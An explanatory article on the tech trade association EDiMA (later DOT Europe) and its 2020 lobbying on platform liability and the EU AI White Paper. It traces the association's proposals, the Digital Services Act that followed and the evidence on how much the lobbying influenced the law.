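# EDiMA's lobbying on the EU's 2020 AI White Paper and on platform liability

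## Who EDiMA was and which EU rules were open in 2020

EDiMA, the European Digital Media Association, was a Brussels trade association that represented large internet companies, including Facebook, Google, Amazon, Apple and Twitter, to the European Union. It was founded in 2000 and renamed DOT Europe in late 2020. In 2020 it was lobbying on two EU projects. One was a revision of the rules on platform liability, which is an online service's legal responsibility for illegal content or goods that its users post. This became the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022. The other was the regulation of AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set out options for this in its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence of 19 February 2020, which led to the AI Act of 2024.

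### The association and its members

The association's entry in the German lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), gives its legal form as AISBL, the Belgian form for an international non-profit body. Siada El Ramly was its Director General in 2020. She had previously held posts at the European Software Association and at Digital Europe, another industry group, according to Bruegel's profile page *Siada El Ramly*. Members' fees normally fund associations of this kind.

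On its website, DOT Europe describes itself as a consensus-based organisation whose members agree on a collective stance. But the members did not always want the same things. Yelp had complained to the Commission about Google, and Spotify about Apple. A paper they could all agree on was likely to be general and avoid competition policy. In December 2020 the Commission proposed the DSA together with the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. At a joint event that week, DOT Europe took the panel on the DSA and left the Digital Markets Act to another trade association, ITI.

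EDiMA (2020) listed 17 members in the press release of 7 January 2020 that launched its paper on liability. Four were marketplaces (Allegro, Amazon, eBay and OLX), three were travel companies (Airbnb, Expedia and TripAdvisor), and three were social networks (Facebook, Snap and Twitter). The rest were Apple, Google, King, Microsoft, Mozilla, Verizon Media and Yelp. In its February reaction to the AI White Paper, EDiMA listed 18 companies, including Spotify and Etsy but not Microsoft. When it answered the DSA consultation, EDiMA again listed 18 companies. That list included TikTok but no longer included TripAdvisor, and Microsoft was still absent.

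Microsoft probably remained a member throughout, although the notes at the foot of two EDiMA press releases left it out. When TikTok joined, as the DSA consultation was getting under way, EDiMA named Microsoft as a member and put the total at 20, which matches the February list plus TikTok and Microsoft. EDiMA's October list included Microsoft and had 19 members, which matches the earlier total without TripAdvisor. A mistake in the notes is much easier to believe than Microsoft leaving and rejoining twice in under ten months. If it was a mistake, EDiMA's members included Microsoft, a major seller of AI software to other businesses, while the AI consultation was open.

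EDiMA changed its name to DOT Europe in the roughly four weeks between 26 October and 24 November 2020, though some accounts date the change to 2021. Its October press release, which called for a new legal safeguard, still carries the name EDiMA, and a trade-press report on that release, Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Major tech firms call for EU legal protection* (2020), is dated 26 October. A paper on a governance body for platforms, dated 24 November, appeared under the name DOT Europe (2020), and in the accompanying press release the association introduced itself as "formerly EDiMA". DOT Europe (2021), then with 21 members, was still explaining its old name when it published its position on the AI Act in September 2021, which may be why some accounts give the later year.

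### Money, staff and access

Lobby groups declare their spending and staff in the EU's Transparency Register. LobbyFacts, a website that republishes the register's data, shows that DOT Europe spent between €700,000 and €799,999 in 2023 and had four full-time lobbyists. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) summarises a study by two campaign groups, which found that the digital industry spent €113 million on EU lobbying that year, so DOT Europe accounted for less than one per cent. Its members also lobbied for themselves. Meta, Microsoft, Twitter and TikTok attended alongside DOT Europe when two commissioners held meetings on disinformation in June 2022.

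Costs and headcount for 2023 are only a rough guide to 2020. According to the same profile, three EDiMA staff held passes to the European Parliament at the start of 2020. Two of the passes lapsed on 23 July, leaving one for the rest of the year. Most of the association's listed meetings that year took place by video.

LobbyFacts lists five high-level meetings with the Commission in 2020:

| Date | Whom EDiMA met | Subject |
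|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Cabinet of Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager | "Digital package"; DSA |
| 27 March | Vice-President Věra Jourová and her cabinet | Disinformation and Covid-19 |
| 7 May | Cabinet of Commissioner Thierry Breton | DSA |
| 23 July | Vice-President Jourová | Covid disinformation; European Democracy Action Plan |
| 16 December | Cabinet of Vice-President Jourová | European Democracy Action Plan; DSA |

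The DSA appears three times in the table, and AI does not appear. The "digital package" of early February may well have included the AI White Paper, which was then 17 days from publication, so EDiMA may still have raised AI at this level. The table also covers only meetings with commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general. The Commission does not routinely publish the meetings of lower-ranking officials, who do much of the drafting.

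### From consultation to law

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. It usually first publishes a short roadmap and then a public consultation, a questionnaire that any company, public body or citizen may answer. The answers are not binding, but Commission staff use them in an impact assessment, which compares the policy options. An internal review body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, checks the draft assessment. The Commission then publishes its proposal, a complete legal text with numbered articles. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, each amend that text and have to agree on a single version before it becomes law.

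The DSA moved through these steps quickly at first. The Commission announced the law on 19 February 2020, in a strategy paper published with the AI White Paper. The consultation ran from 2 June to 8 September, according to a business briefing, the ICC's *Digital Services Act Scene Setter* (2020). A month later, on 8 October, the Commission sent its draft impact assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. The Board held its hearing on 4 November and gave a positive opinion with a reservation, asking among other things for a clearer account of how the DSA would fit with existing sector-specific laws. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) followed on 15 December. Negotiations then took most of two years.

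Groups that submit their views early have an advantage under a timetable like that. EDiMA published its liability paper six weeks before the Commission announced the DSA and almost five months before the consultation opened. Outside bodies can also comment later. ERGA (2021), the group of Europe's audiovisual regulators, published a position paper before the proposal, answered the consultation, and commented again on the proposed text in March 2021.

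A white paper comes before a legislative proposal. It sets out ideas and has no articles to amend, so a company responding to one on AI argues about which kinds of AI the law should cover or how strict it should be. The Commission proposed the AI Act fourteen months after it published the AI White Paper.

| Date | Platform liability | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2020 | EDiMA publishes its liability paper | |
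| 19 February 2020 | Commission announces the DSA | Commission publishes the AI White Paper and opens a consultation |
| 2 June 2020 | DSA consultation opens | |
| 14 June 2020 | | AI consultation closes |
| 8 September 2020 | DSA consultation closes | |
| 15 December 2020 | Commission proposes the DSA | |
| 21 April 2021 | | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| October 2022 | EU adopts the DSA | |
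| 2024 | DSA applies in full from 17 February | EU adopts the AI Act |

For not quite two weeks in June 2020 both consultations were open, and the association's small staff had two sets of answers to prepare.

### What the E-Commerce Directive already said

The DSA built on the E-Commerce Directive, which since 2000 had set the conditions under which online intermediaries are exempt from liability. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve through their national laws, while a regulation such as the DSA applies directly in every member state. In its response to the DSA consultation, EDiMA asked the Commission to reaffirm three principles of the E-Commerce Directive.

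Under the country-of-origin principle in Article 3, an online service answers mainly to the authorities of the EU state where it is based. For Facebook, Google and Twitter, which run their European businesses from Dublin, that state is Ireland. Another country may act against a particular service on grounds such as public security or consumer protection, but it must normally first notify the Commission and ask the home state to act. The principle does not cover some fields, including copyright. It appeals to platforms because they deal with one main supervisor and one body of law, where they might otherwise face 27.

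Article 14 contains the hosting exemption, which EDiMA calls "limited liability". A service that stores its users' content is not liable for that content as long as it does not know the content is illegal. Once it knows, it stays exempt only if it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it. Otherwise, national law decides whether the service is liable. In *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, the legal scholar Christoph Busch stresses that the directive only exempts platforms from liability and contains no rule that makes them liable. He contrasts the directive with Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, under which a platform's protection does not depend on what it knows.

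The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exemption in two cases against companies that were EDiMA members in 2020, *Google France v. Louis Vuitton* (2010) and *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011). It held that a service loses the protection if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. This left platforms unsure whether searching for illegal posts would make them "active" or give them knowledge that could expose them to liability. EDiMA's January 2020 proposal, the Online Responsibility Framework, was largely a response to this uncertainty.

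Article 15, the general monitoring ban, prohibits member states from requiring intermediaries to monitor everything their users post. It covers only general duties, so a court can still order a platform to remove a particular item. The ban also supports the hosting exemption, because a platform required to check every post could hardly claim that it didn't know what it was hosting.

The directive lacked a common procedure for notice and action, the process in which someone reports illegal content and the platform decides what to do about it. Several member states wrote their own. Some went further, and Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave social networks 24 hours from a complaint to remove "manifestly unlawful" content. Austria and France passed similar laws, although the French Constitutional Council struck down key parts of France's in June 2020, the month the DSA consultation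 opened. Busch counts the growing patchwork of national laws among the main reasons the Commission reopened the subject. EDiMA's members disliked the patchwork for their own reason, which was that each new national law weakened the promise of a single home supervisor.

### Two meanings of "liability"

"Liability" meant different things in the two 2020 debates. Platform liability, which Article 14 governs, arises when, for example, a seller offers counterfeit trainers on an online marketplace and the brand's owner sues the marketplace. The court would ask whether the marketplace knew about the listing and how quickly it removed it.

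Suppose a hospital buys AI software that reads X-rays, the software misses a tumour, and the patient seeks compensation. The patient might have a claim against the developer, the hospital or the doctor who relied on the result. The hosting exemption does not apply, because no user has posted anything. This is a case of AI liability, the responsibility for damage that an AI system causes. In 2020, the EU's 1985 product liability rules and national negligence law governed such cases. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems but does not cover platform liability or AI liability, and it gives an injured person no claim to damages.

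AI regulation and platform liability can be confused when a platform uses AI to moderate content. An automated filter on Facebook is an AI system, but if it misses a terrorist video, platform liability rules determine whether Facebook is legally responsible for the video. DOT Europe's register entry, as LobbyFacts reproduces it, lists intermediary liability, AI and product liability as separate files.

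## What EDiMA proposed on platform liability

In its 2020 papers on platform liability, EDiMA argued that the hosting exemption gives services a reason not to look for illegal content. The exemption protects a service that does not know about such content, so a service that looks for it may lose its protection by finding some. EDiMA called this a "perverse incentive" when it launched the Online Responsibility Framework on 7 January 2020. It wanted the Commission to remove the incentive and keep the exemption.

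### How a search could lead to liability

A platform that searches for illegal posts can lose the exemption in two ways. It may acquire knowledge of those posts, or it may appear "active" in the Court of Justice's sense, because inspecting everything users upload can make it seem to control that content. When EDiMA published a paper on legal safeguards in October 2020, Insurance Journal (2020) reported companies' worry that if they removed posts voluntarily, for instance with algorithms, a court might decide they had "actual knowledge" of any illegal posts that remained.

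A marketplace might have a million listings, some of them for counterfeit watches, and run no checks. If a watchmaker sued over a listing that nobody had reported, the marketplace would answer that it did not know about it.

Now suppose the marketplace scans every listing with software and passes the suspicious ones to its staff. It removes 5,000 fakes but misses one, and the watchmaker sues over that one. The watchmaker can argue that the marketplace was active because it examined every listing. If the software flagged this listing and an employee cleared it by mistake, the watchmaker can add that the marketplace had seen the facts. If either argument succeeds, the marketplace loses the exemption, and national trade mark law decides whether it must pay. The marketplace is then in a weaker position in court than if it had never looked, although it hosts far fewer fakes.

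EDiMA proposed a legal safeguard that would let a company search for illegal content and remove it without taking on extra liability for trying. Insurance Journal reported that EDiMA was sending the Commission, the Parliament and the Council draft amendments that kept providers accountable if they ignored a substantiated notice of a specific illegality. In the example, the watchmaker would first have to report the listing, and the marketplace would risk liability only if it then did nothing.

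An employee may recognise a fake and leave it online anyway, which is much worse than overlooking it. A rule that made platforms liable only after outside notices would treat the two alike, so a workable safeguard has to protect a platform when it overlooks a fake in good faith, but not when it finds one and ignores it.

### The Online Responsibility Framework

The framework's main idea was to separate responsibility from liability. Liability concerns a single item, such as whether a marketplace knew about a particular illegal listing. According to DOT Europe's summary of the framework on its website, responsibility concerns how a provider deals with illegal content "at a systemic level". An overseer might look at whether people can easily report a listing and whether sellers can appeal. A company with poor systems would answer to the overseer, but would not become liable for every illegal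 listing on its site as a result.

EDiMA had a practical reason for wanting the two kept apart. Any system that handles millions of posts makes mistakes, and if each mistake could lead to a lawsuit, the safest policy would be to delete anything doubtful. EDiMA warned in its safeguards paper that a duty to police all content would "inevitably infringe on the fundamental rights to speech and privacy" (quoted in Belton, 2020, *Tech asks EU for hate-speech moderation protection*).

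The proposed framework was "horizontal", meaning it would set one baseline for all kinds of illegal content and many kinds of service. EU law had been moving towards separate rules for video platforms, copyright and terrorist content, and DOT Europe gives the resulting complexity as a reason for the proposal. The January press release describes a system that would "permit and encourage" companies to do more, but it lists nothing they would have to do. A series of follow-up papers gave more detail.

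| Date in 2020 | Paper | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | "Responsibility Online" | A responsibility framework, with the hosting exemption kept |
| During the DSA consultation | Paper on the E-Commerce Directive | Keep the directive's three main principles |
| 12 October | "A Legal Basis to Act" | Limit the DSA to illegal content |
| 26 October | "Introduction of Necessary Safeguards" | Protect voluntary searches; set standards for notices and appeals |
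| 24 November | "Introduction of a Governance Body" | Set up an oversight structure |

The October safeguards paper comes closest to a list of duties. In its press release, EDiMA recommended that notices of illegal content include a minimum amount of information and that a person review any appeal against a removal. The notice standard would mainly protect platforms, since they would no longer have to act on a message saying only that "this shop sells fakes", while human review would protect users at the platforms' expense.

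EDiMA became firmer about oversight as the year went on. City AM's *Tech giants lobby EU not to hold them liable for illegal content* reported that in January it said only that a new approach "might require some form of oversight", to which private actors and public authorities could contribute. Powell (2020), in *Tech companies pressure EU on new digital laws*, summarised a Financial Times report that the companies accepted that an independent EU-level watchdog might be necessary. By 24 November DOT Europe was calling oversight "a necessary component of the DSA". The legal safeguard EDiMA wanted probably explains much of the change, since the association was in effect offering to accept a supervisor in return for protection from lawsuits. A company that can search for and delete content without legal risk may delete too much, and in October EDiMA proposed that somebody should supervise companies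 for such "overaction".

EDiMA also used supervision to distinguish its proposal from American law. *Tech Groups ask EU to limit liability for content moderation* (2020), a news item from the International Institute of Communications, repeated the Financial Times's description of the safeguard as similar to Section 230 in the United States. EDiMA rejected the comparison in its release. The "Good Samaritan" part of Section 230 also protects companies that remove lawful material, and EDiMA said many people saw it as carte blanche to do so. Belton adds that American law treats moderation as the platform's own speech, which leaves users little room to challenge it. EDiMA wanted users to be able to appeal internally and then go to court.

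### The submission to the DSA consultation

EDiMA's press release on its consultation response is undated. EDiMA must have submitted the response during the three-month consultation, and the best guess is early September 2020, shortly before the deadline. According to the release, the first follow-up paper had come out the day before. The later papers appeared two to four weeks apart, starting on 12 October.

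EDiMA made five requests. Repeating its disincentive argument, it asked for legal certainty, safeguards and incentives for companies that go beyond their legal duties. It asked the Commission to reaffirm the three principles of the E-Commerce Directive. The remaining requests were to treat illegal and harmful content differently, to clarify notice and action, and to build a framework with room for a wide variety of services.

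The Commission showed little resistance to the request to reaffirm the hosting exemption. According to Powell's summary, Commissioner Thierry Breton said in January that the EU would not remove or water down limited liability. A safeguard for voluntary searches was new, at least in binding law, but the Commission was already considering one. Bloomberg had a draft of the Commission's plans on the day EDiMA published its safeguards paper, and Insurance Journal reported that the plans might include a clause allowing companies to search without losing their exemption.

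The distinction between illegal and harmful content matters because the hosting exemption only deals with illegality. Selling a counterfeit watch is illegal, but a false claim that a vaccine causes infertility may do great harm and still be lawful in most of the EU. If the DSA had required platforms to remove harmful posts as well, they would have had to decide what counts as harm. In the release for "A Legal Basis to Act", EDiMA argued that some illegal content has legal definitions that can trigger action, whereas harmful content needs more definition and member states approach it differently. It also warned of severe effects on freedom of expression. For harmful content, it proposed non-binding measures: more dialogue and closer cooperation with national authorities. Agence Europe's *Digital services, a new position from platforms lobby* called the document "relatively superficial".

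A clearer notice procedure would have helped platforms tell when they count as knowing about illegal content, because the E-Commerce Directive does not specify what a notice must contain before a platform has to act on it. The request that rules allow for the variety of services reflects EDiMA's membership, which ranged from Airbnb to Mozilla. A duty that suits a video site, such as matching uploads against a database of known clips, makes little sense for a holiday rental site.

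### Was the disincentive real?

The "active role" cases give EDiMA less support than its argument needs. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace gives up its neutral position when it helps sellers by optimising the presentation of their offers or promoting them. The Court did not say that looking for counterfeits has the same effect. The judgment is more helpful to EDiMA on the question of knowledge, because the Court said that a marketplace can become aware of an illegal listing through its own investigation. But the Court also asked whether a "diligent economic operator" should have spotted the illegality, so a marketplace that deliberately ignores illegal listings could also lose its protection from liability.

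In a September 2017 policy paper on tackling illegal content online, the Commission took the view that platforms do not lose their liability exemption merely because they take proactive measures, including using automatic tools. A platform that finds something illegal this way must still remove it quickly. The paper was reassuring for platforms but did not bind courts, and neither did a 2018 Commission recommendation that repeated the view.

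By the end of 2020 the Commission's staff had largely accepted EDiMA's diagnosis. Buiten (2021) reports in *The Digital Services Act* that their impact assessment found a "paradox of incentives", in which a claimant could use a platform's own searches as evidence that it was active. The German think tank cep had reached much the same view in *Liability for illegal content online*, which says that providers have little incentive to tackle illegal content proactively and that national courts disagree about which providers count as active.

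It is unclear whether this legal doubt changed what companies did. EDiMA's January and October press releases cite no platform that lost its exemption because it had searched for illegal content, and large platforms were searching anyway. Buiten describes YouTube's database for detecting copyrighted videos and a scheme Amazon began in 2017 to identify counterfeits by giving each product a unique barcode. She also describes moderation as central to the advertising business, since platforms select and arrange content to keep people on the site. Companies with that much to gain from moderating were unlikely to stop because of a doubtful reading of Article 14. EDiMA's best-known members were large companies, though a small firm without a legal department might well have been more cautious.

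The Court dealt with most of the "active role" problem in June 2021, in *YouTube and Cyando*, two joined cases about copyright infringement on a video site and a file-hosting service. It held that a platform does not become active merely by using technology to detect infringing videos, so in the watch example, the scan itself would no longer count against the marketplace. It also held that a platform loses the exemption only if it knows of specific illegal acts, and that a general awareness that some users break the law is not enough.

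The platform could still be liable for the listing its employee cleared by mistake. Buiten cites a similar example from the legal scholar Aleksandra Kuczerawy, in which a moderator trained to look for one kind of illegality watches a video and fails to notice that it is illegal for a different reason. Because the moderator saw the video, a court could find that the platform knew or should have known it was illegal. EDiMA was right about this risk, though it is much narrower than a general penalty for searching for illegal content. It also affects human review more than automatic scanning, which is unfortunate because people are better than filters at judging context.

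### Objections and replies

European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil and human rights groups, had objected to a Good Samaritan rule well before EDiMA proposed one. In its paper *European Commission Workshop on Fundamental Rights and Digital Platforms* (2017), EDRi argued that such a rule would make it easier for companies to restrict more content, including lawful content. It expected governments to then pressure companies to delete whatever the governments disliked, without going to court. In the United States, where companies had had this protection for 21 years, EDRi saw no perceptible benefit to the fight against serious crimes such as child abuse.

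EDiMA's October paper addresses part of this criticism. Its proposed safeguard covers only illegal content, and the paper adds oversight, human review and access to the courts. Its answer on government pressure is weaker, because a company can currently tell a minister that searching is legally risky, and the safeguard would remove that excuse. EDiMA could respond to the American record by saying that its version differs from Section 230, but the differences it lists restrain excessive removal and give no reason to expect that European companies would find more crime.

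*Platform Regulation Done Right* (Berthélémy and Penfrat, 2020), EDRi's position paper on the DSA, agrees with EDiMA in defending limited liability and opposing general monitoring. It would also have widened the exemption, making a platform liable only if it refused to remove content that a court had declared illegal. A user's notice would oblige the platform to check the content and give a reasoned reply, but would not make it liable. This rule would remove EDiMA's disincentive to search for illegal content, because knowledge gained from a search would have no legal consequence. However, the watchmaker would need a court ruling before the marketplace faced any risk of liability. EDRi did not mean its paper for marketplaces, which it wanted the DSA to treat separately from social networks.

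The two organisations differed over platforms' business model. Berthélémy and Penfrat argue that platforms profit from provocative material because it holds attention and sells advertising, so no removal or filter law can solve the problem. They wanted the largest platforms to open their networks to competitors, and a European regulator to audit any voluntary system that stops deleted content from reappearing. EDiMA could cite its own support for oversight in response to the call for audits, but its framework is about removing illegal content and does not address the argument about advertising.

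Consumer groups cared more about who pays when a product bought online is dangerous. BEUC, the umbrella body for European consumer organisations, wanted marketplaces themselves to be liable in some cases, such as when they have a predominant influence over the seller. In February 2020, groups in its network reported that 66 per cent of 250 products bought on marketplaces such as Amazon, AliExpress, eBay and Wish failed EU safety rules. EDiMA could reply, based on its papers, that a legal safeguard would encourage marketplaces to look for such products. That might well reduce the number of unsafe products on sale, but it would not help a buyer whose charger has caught fire and whose seller cannot be found.

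Buiten's criticism of the Commission's proposal also applies to EDiMA's separation of responsibility from liability. A regulator can fine a platform that neglects its duties, but the person harmed gains nothing from the fine. She would make the exemption depend on compliance, so a platform with poor systems could lose it. The Commission's staff had rejected this option because it would burden public authorities and create legal uncertainty. EDiMA could also object to the uncertainty, since a platform would not know whether it was exempt until a court had examined its whole system. That objection is fair, but it does not address the injured person's lack of compensation.

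Rights holders and media companies thought the existing rules required too little of platforms. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU 2020) said it was "no longer tenable" to let major platforms alone decide how people find and share content, and it wanted them to act against harmful content as well as illegal content. The European Parliament briefing *The functioning of the Internal Market for Digital Services* (2020) gives a legal reason for requiring more of intermediaries, which is that they may create the risk of infringements by offering their services and are well placed to stop those infringements. Many rights holders also wanted a "stay-down" duty, under which a platform that has removed a pirated film must keep out later copies.

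EDiMA had answered demands of this kind before. An earlier, undated EDiMA paper, *Towards a workable and balanced environment for online intermediaries*, argues that the cost of general monitoring would hold back start-ups, and Belton quotes the October paper on "insurmountable operational barriers" for smaller providers. The argument sounds self-serving because EDiMA's members included Google and Amazon, which could afford filters and already ran them. But Berthélémy and Penfrat, who had no wish to help those companies, make the same point, arguing that compulsory upload filters strengthen the biggest platforms because few others can pay for them.

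## How the Digital Services Act compares with EDiMA's requests

The DSA that the EU adopted in October 2022 gave EDiMA nearly everything it asked for on liability. It also subjected the largest platforms to risk assessments, audits and fines that EDiMA had not requested. The table compares EDiMA's main requests with the adopted text, as published by the Council of the European Union (2022).

| EDiMA's request | Provision in the DSA | Did EDiMA get it? |
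|---|---|---|
| Keep the hosting exemption | Article 6 | Yes, with a new exception for some marketplaces |
| Protect voluntary searches | Article 7 | Yes, on conditions |
| Keep the general monitoring ban | Article 8 | Yes |
| Keep the country-of-origin principle | Article 2(3) | Partly, because the Commission supervises the largest platforms |
| Set minimum contents for notices | Article 16 | Yes, with new duties for platforms |
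| Have a person review appeals | Article 20 | Yes, and for more kinds of complaint |
| Cover illegal content only | Articles 3, 34 and 35 | Partly |

### The exemption and voluntary searches

Article 6 repeats the hosting exemption of the E-Commerce Directive almost word for word. Under the new exception, a marketplace cannot use the exemption against claims under consumer protection law if it presents an offer in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the marketplace itself is the seller. BEUC had wanted marketplaces to be liable in more cases.

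Article 7 of the DSA contains the safeguard EDiMA wanted, under which a provider does not lose the exemption "solely because" it searches for illegal content on its own initiative, provided it acts in good faith and diligently. Parliament and the Council added those two conditions to the Commission's draft. In the watch example, the provider could still lose the exemption for the listing that an employee cleared by mistake, because under Recital 22 a provider can gain actual knowledge through its own investigations, and Article 7 does not stop that knowledge from counting.

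The safeguard may have changed little in practice. The Court of Justice had already ruled in June 2021 that using detection technology does not make a platform active. The law firm Wiggin, commenting on EDiMA's October 2020 paper, knew of no case in which a European court had held a "Good Samaritan" liable. It added that the terms of service of EDiMA's members routinely reserve the right to remove illegal content.

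Article 8 keeps the monitoring ban and arguably widens it. The old ban applied to member states, whereas Article 8 rules out a general monitoring obligation without specifying who might impose it.

### Notices and appeals

Article 16 requires every hosting service to give people an electronic way to report illegal content. The form must let senders explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, provide their name and email address, and state that they believe the report is accurate. Senders who report child sexual abuse material may stay anonymous.

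A notice gives the service knowledge of illegal content if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A watchmaker who links to a listing and explains why the serial number is impossible has probably met that test. A restaurant owner who complains that a review is a lie probably has not, because the review site cannot tell who is right. The test gives companies like Yelp valuable protection. In return, services must acknowledge each notice, decide on it promptly and tell the sender the outcome.

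EDiMA had recommended that a person review complaints about removals. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from leaving them entirely to software. It also covers complaints about account suspensions and lost advertising income, and complaints from people whose notices the platform rejected. Users have six months to complain, free of charge. Under Article 21, they can then go to a certified independent body, whose decision does not bind the platform. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees.

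The DSA partly meets EDiMA's request for a law that suits different kinds of service. It generally exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover from its rules on complaints. It also places more duties on public platforms than on simple hosting services, and the most on the very largest platforms.

### Harmful content

EDiMA had asked the Commission to keep harmful but lawful content out of the DSA. The adopted law defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or a member state's law, and does not require platforms to remove lawful posts. A platform may still ban such posts under its own rules, but Article 17 requires it to tell the user why.

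Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA address harmful content by requiring platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and the wellbeing of minors. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* notes a strong consensus that disinformation is one of these risks. For example, YouTube need not delete a video that falsely claims a vaccine causes infertility, but it must consider whether its recommendation system is spreading such videos widely enough to endanger public health and, if so, act to reduce the risk. EDiMA had proposed dialogue and cooperation for this kind of content. The DSA imposed a legal duty on the largest companies, though it left them considerable freedom over how to respond.

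### Supervision and penalties

EDiMA asked for oversight and in November 2020, by then under a new name, offered three models: an independent EU body, national regulators each supervising the companies based in their country, or national regulators each acting within their own territory with coordination at EU level. The second model was the closest to the country-of-origin principle. EDiMA also wanted the oversight body to hold rights holders, users and the police to account, arguing that platforms could not tackle illegal activity alone.

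The DSA combines elements of these models. A regulator in the company's home state, the Digital Services Coordinator, supervises most services, and a European board brings the coordinators together. But the Commission supervises the largest platforms' systemic-risk duties, so Google and Facebook can no longer expect to deal mainly with Ireland. The Commission's first list of very large services, in April 2023, included services owned by eight of the 19 companies that were EDiMA members in late 2020.

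Those companies must pay for an independent audit every year and contribute to the cost of their own supervision. The Commission can fine them up to six per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, demand a detailed plan to correct a breach, and impose periodic penalties. The November press release described a body that would "monitor, oversee and advise" and did not mention fines. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million, on X (formerly Twitter).

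Busch (2023) contrasts the DSA's strong emphasis on enforcement with the E-Commerce Directive, which relied on self-regulation and left member states wide discretion. EDiMA kept the old liability rules, but its biggest members largely lost the loose supervision that had accompanied them.

### The evidence on influence

When the Commission published its DSA proposal on 15 December 2020, EDiMA, by then called DOT Europe, was "encouraged" that the text included some points from EDiMA's January paper. The group said it needed more time to respond in detail and wanted to see how the DSA would fit with existing law. According to Wiggin's *DOT Europe gets reaction on the EU Commission's proposals*, Siada El Ramly welcomed the proposal at a panel after the launch but warned that much would depend on the details. EDRi's *'A for effort'* (2020) was more critical, calling the package an important step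 that fell short of the change needed to rein in Big Tech.

In *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance*, Kausche and Weiss make the strongest claim that platforms shaped the law. They traced Google's and Meta's activities from 2020 to 2022 through 214 documents, including legislative drafts and records of lobby meetings. They call the DSA a weak form of regulatory capture, meaning that it improved on the old rules but served the platforms better than the public. In their account, the platforms replaced "liability" on the agenda with "responsibility".

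EDiMA's January 2020 framework was built on that distinction, but the language was older. The European Commission had subtitled its 2017 policy paper "Towards an enhanced responsibility of online platforms", and one of the paper's stated aims was to clarify the position of platforms that take "Good Samaritan" action. EDiMA may have reinforced the Commission's thinking, but it did not originate the idea.

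Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024), in *Platform lobbying*, were more cautious about cause and effect. They sorted companies' efforts to influence the DSA between 2019 and 2022 into five strategies: meeting policymakers, building coalitions, mobilising users, public relations, and funding research or events. They drew on the EU's lobby register, documents released under freedom of information rules, press coverage and the work of campaign groups.

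The researchers found that companies relied mainly on meetings and coalitions. Google reported 33 meetings with the Commission in 2020, while a holiday-rental association that asked to see Vestager met a member of her cabinet instead. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft funded Allied for Startups, which opposed special duties for the largest firms in the name of small businesses. Facebook spent almost €7 million on related newspaper advertisements in Germany in the first nine months of 2021. They found no sign that platforms had sent their users notifications against the DSA, a tactic the researchers had expected based on earlier work on platform power.

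Gorwa and colleagues did not measure whether this lobbying changed the law, and they doubt that anyone could. The consultation alone drew 2,863 responses, and the final negotiations took place behind closed doors. They don't name EDiMA, but they observe that companies sometimes work through trade associations when their own involvement would look bad. This is one reason a company as well connected as Google might find EDiMA useful.

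In December 2020, *Big Tech brings out the big guns*, an article by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, listed 158 high-level Commission meetings on the DSA and the Digital Markets Act. Thirteen organisations had attended three or more. EDiMA was not among them, so it attended at most two, which is how many EDRi attended. Seven of EDiMA's members attended 22 in total, including five for Google and four each for Snap and Spotify. If meetings with the Commission's leadership made a difference, the members' own meetings probably mattered more than EDiMA's.

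Later counts show that the same companies kept lobbying after the proposal. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), a joint study by the Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, counted more than 270 meetings on the two laws, three quarters of them with industry. By January 2022, members of the European Parliament had recorded 613 meetings on the DSA, 23 of them with Google, according to Agence Europe's *A report by Corporate Europe Observatory highlights weight of lobbying*. These figures are good evidence of access, but they cannot show what policymakers would have done without the meetings.

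Another, simpler explanation for the match is that lawmakers wanted to keep the old principles anyway. Breton had ruled out weakening limited liability the same month EDiMA published its framework. According to the European Commission's proposal, Parliament called in October 2020 for an ambitious reform that would preserve the liability regime, the monitoring ban and the internal market clause. EDiMA listed the same three principles, though it used another name for the last. EDRi, which disagreed with EDiMA about much else, also defended the first two. EDiMA's request for minimum contents in notices had a precedent too, in the Commission's 2018 recommendation.

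News Media Europe, which represents news publishers, disagreed with EDiMA and wanted "systemic" platforms to face secondary liability and a special duty of care. EDiMA and its members may have helped to defeat such demands, though the Act's text would show little sign of it. Still, where EDiMA got what it wanted, it was mostly asking for what the Commission or Parliament already favoured.

### The exemption after Russmedia

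The wording of Article 6 has not changed since 2022, but in December 2025 the Court of Justice limited what the exemption covers. The case began when an unidentified user of a Romanian classified-ads site run by Russmedia posted an advertisement with a woman's photographs and phone number, falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. She sued and won. An appeal court then cleared Russmedia, ruling that it was merely a host, according to Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible*. A further appeal brought the case to the Court of Justice.

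The Court ruled on 2 December that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in its users' advertisements, meaning it shared responsibility for how and why the site used the data. Russmedia therefore had duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid them, as Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) explains. Before publishing an advertisement, the operator must check whether it contains sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life, and whether publishing it would be lawful.

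This reverses the incentive that EDiMA complained about. Russmedia removed the advertisement quickly once it knew, as the exemption requires, but was still responsible because it had not checked the advertisement before publication. The monitoring ban did not protect Russmedia either, even though a marketplace can hardly find advertisements containing sensitive data without examining the rest.

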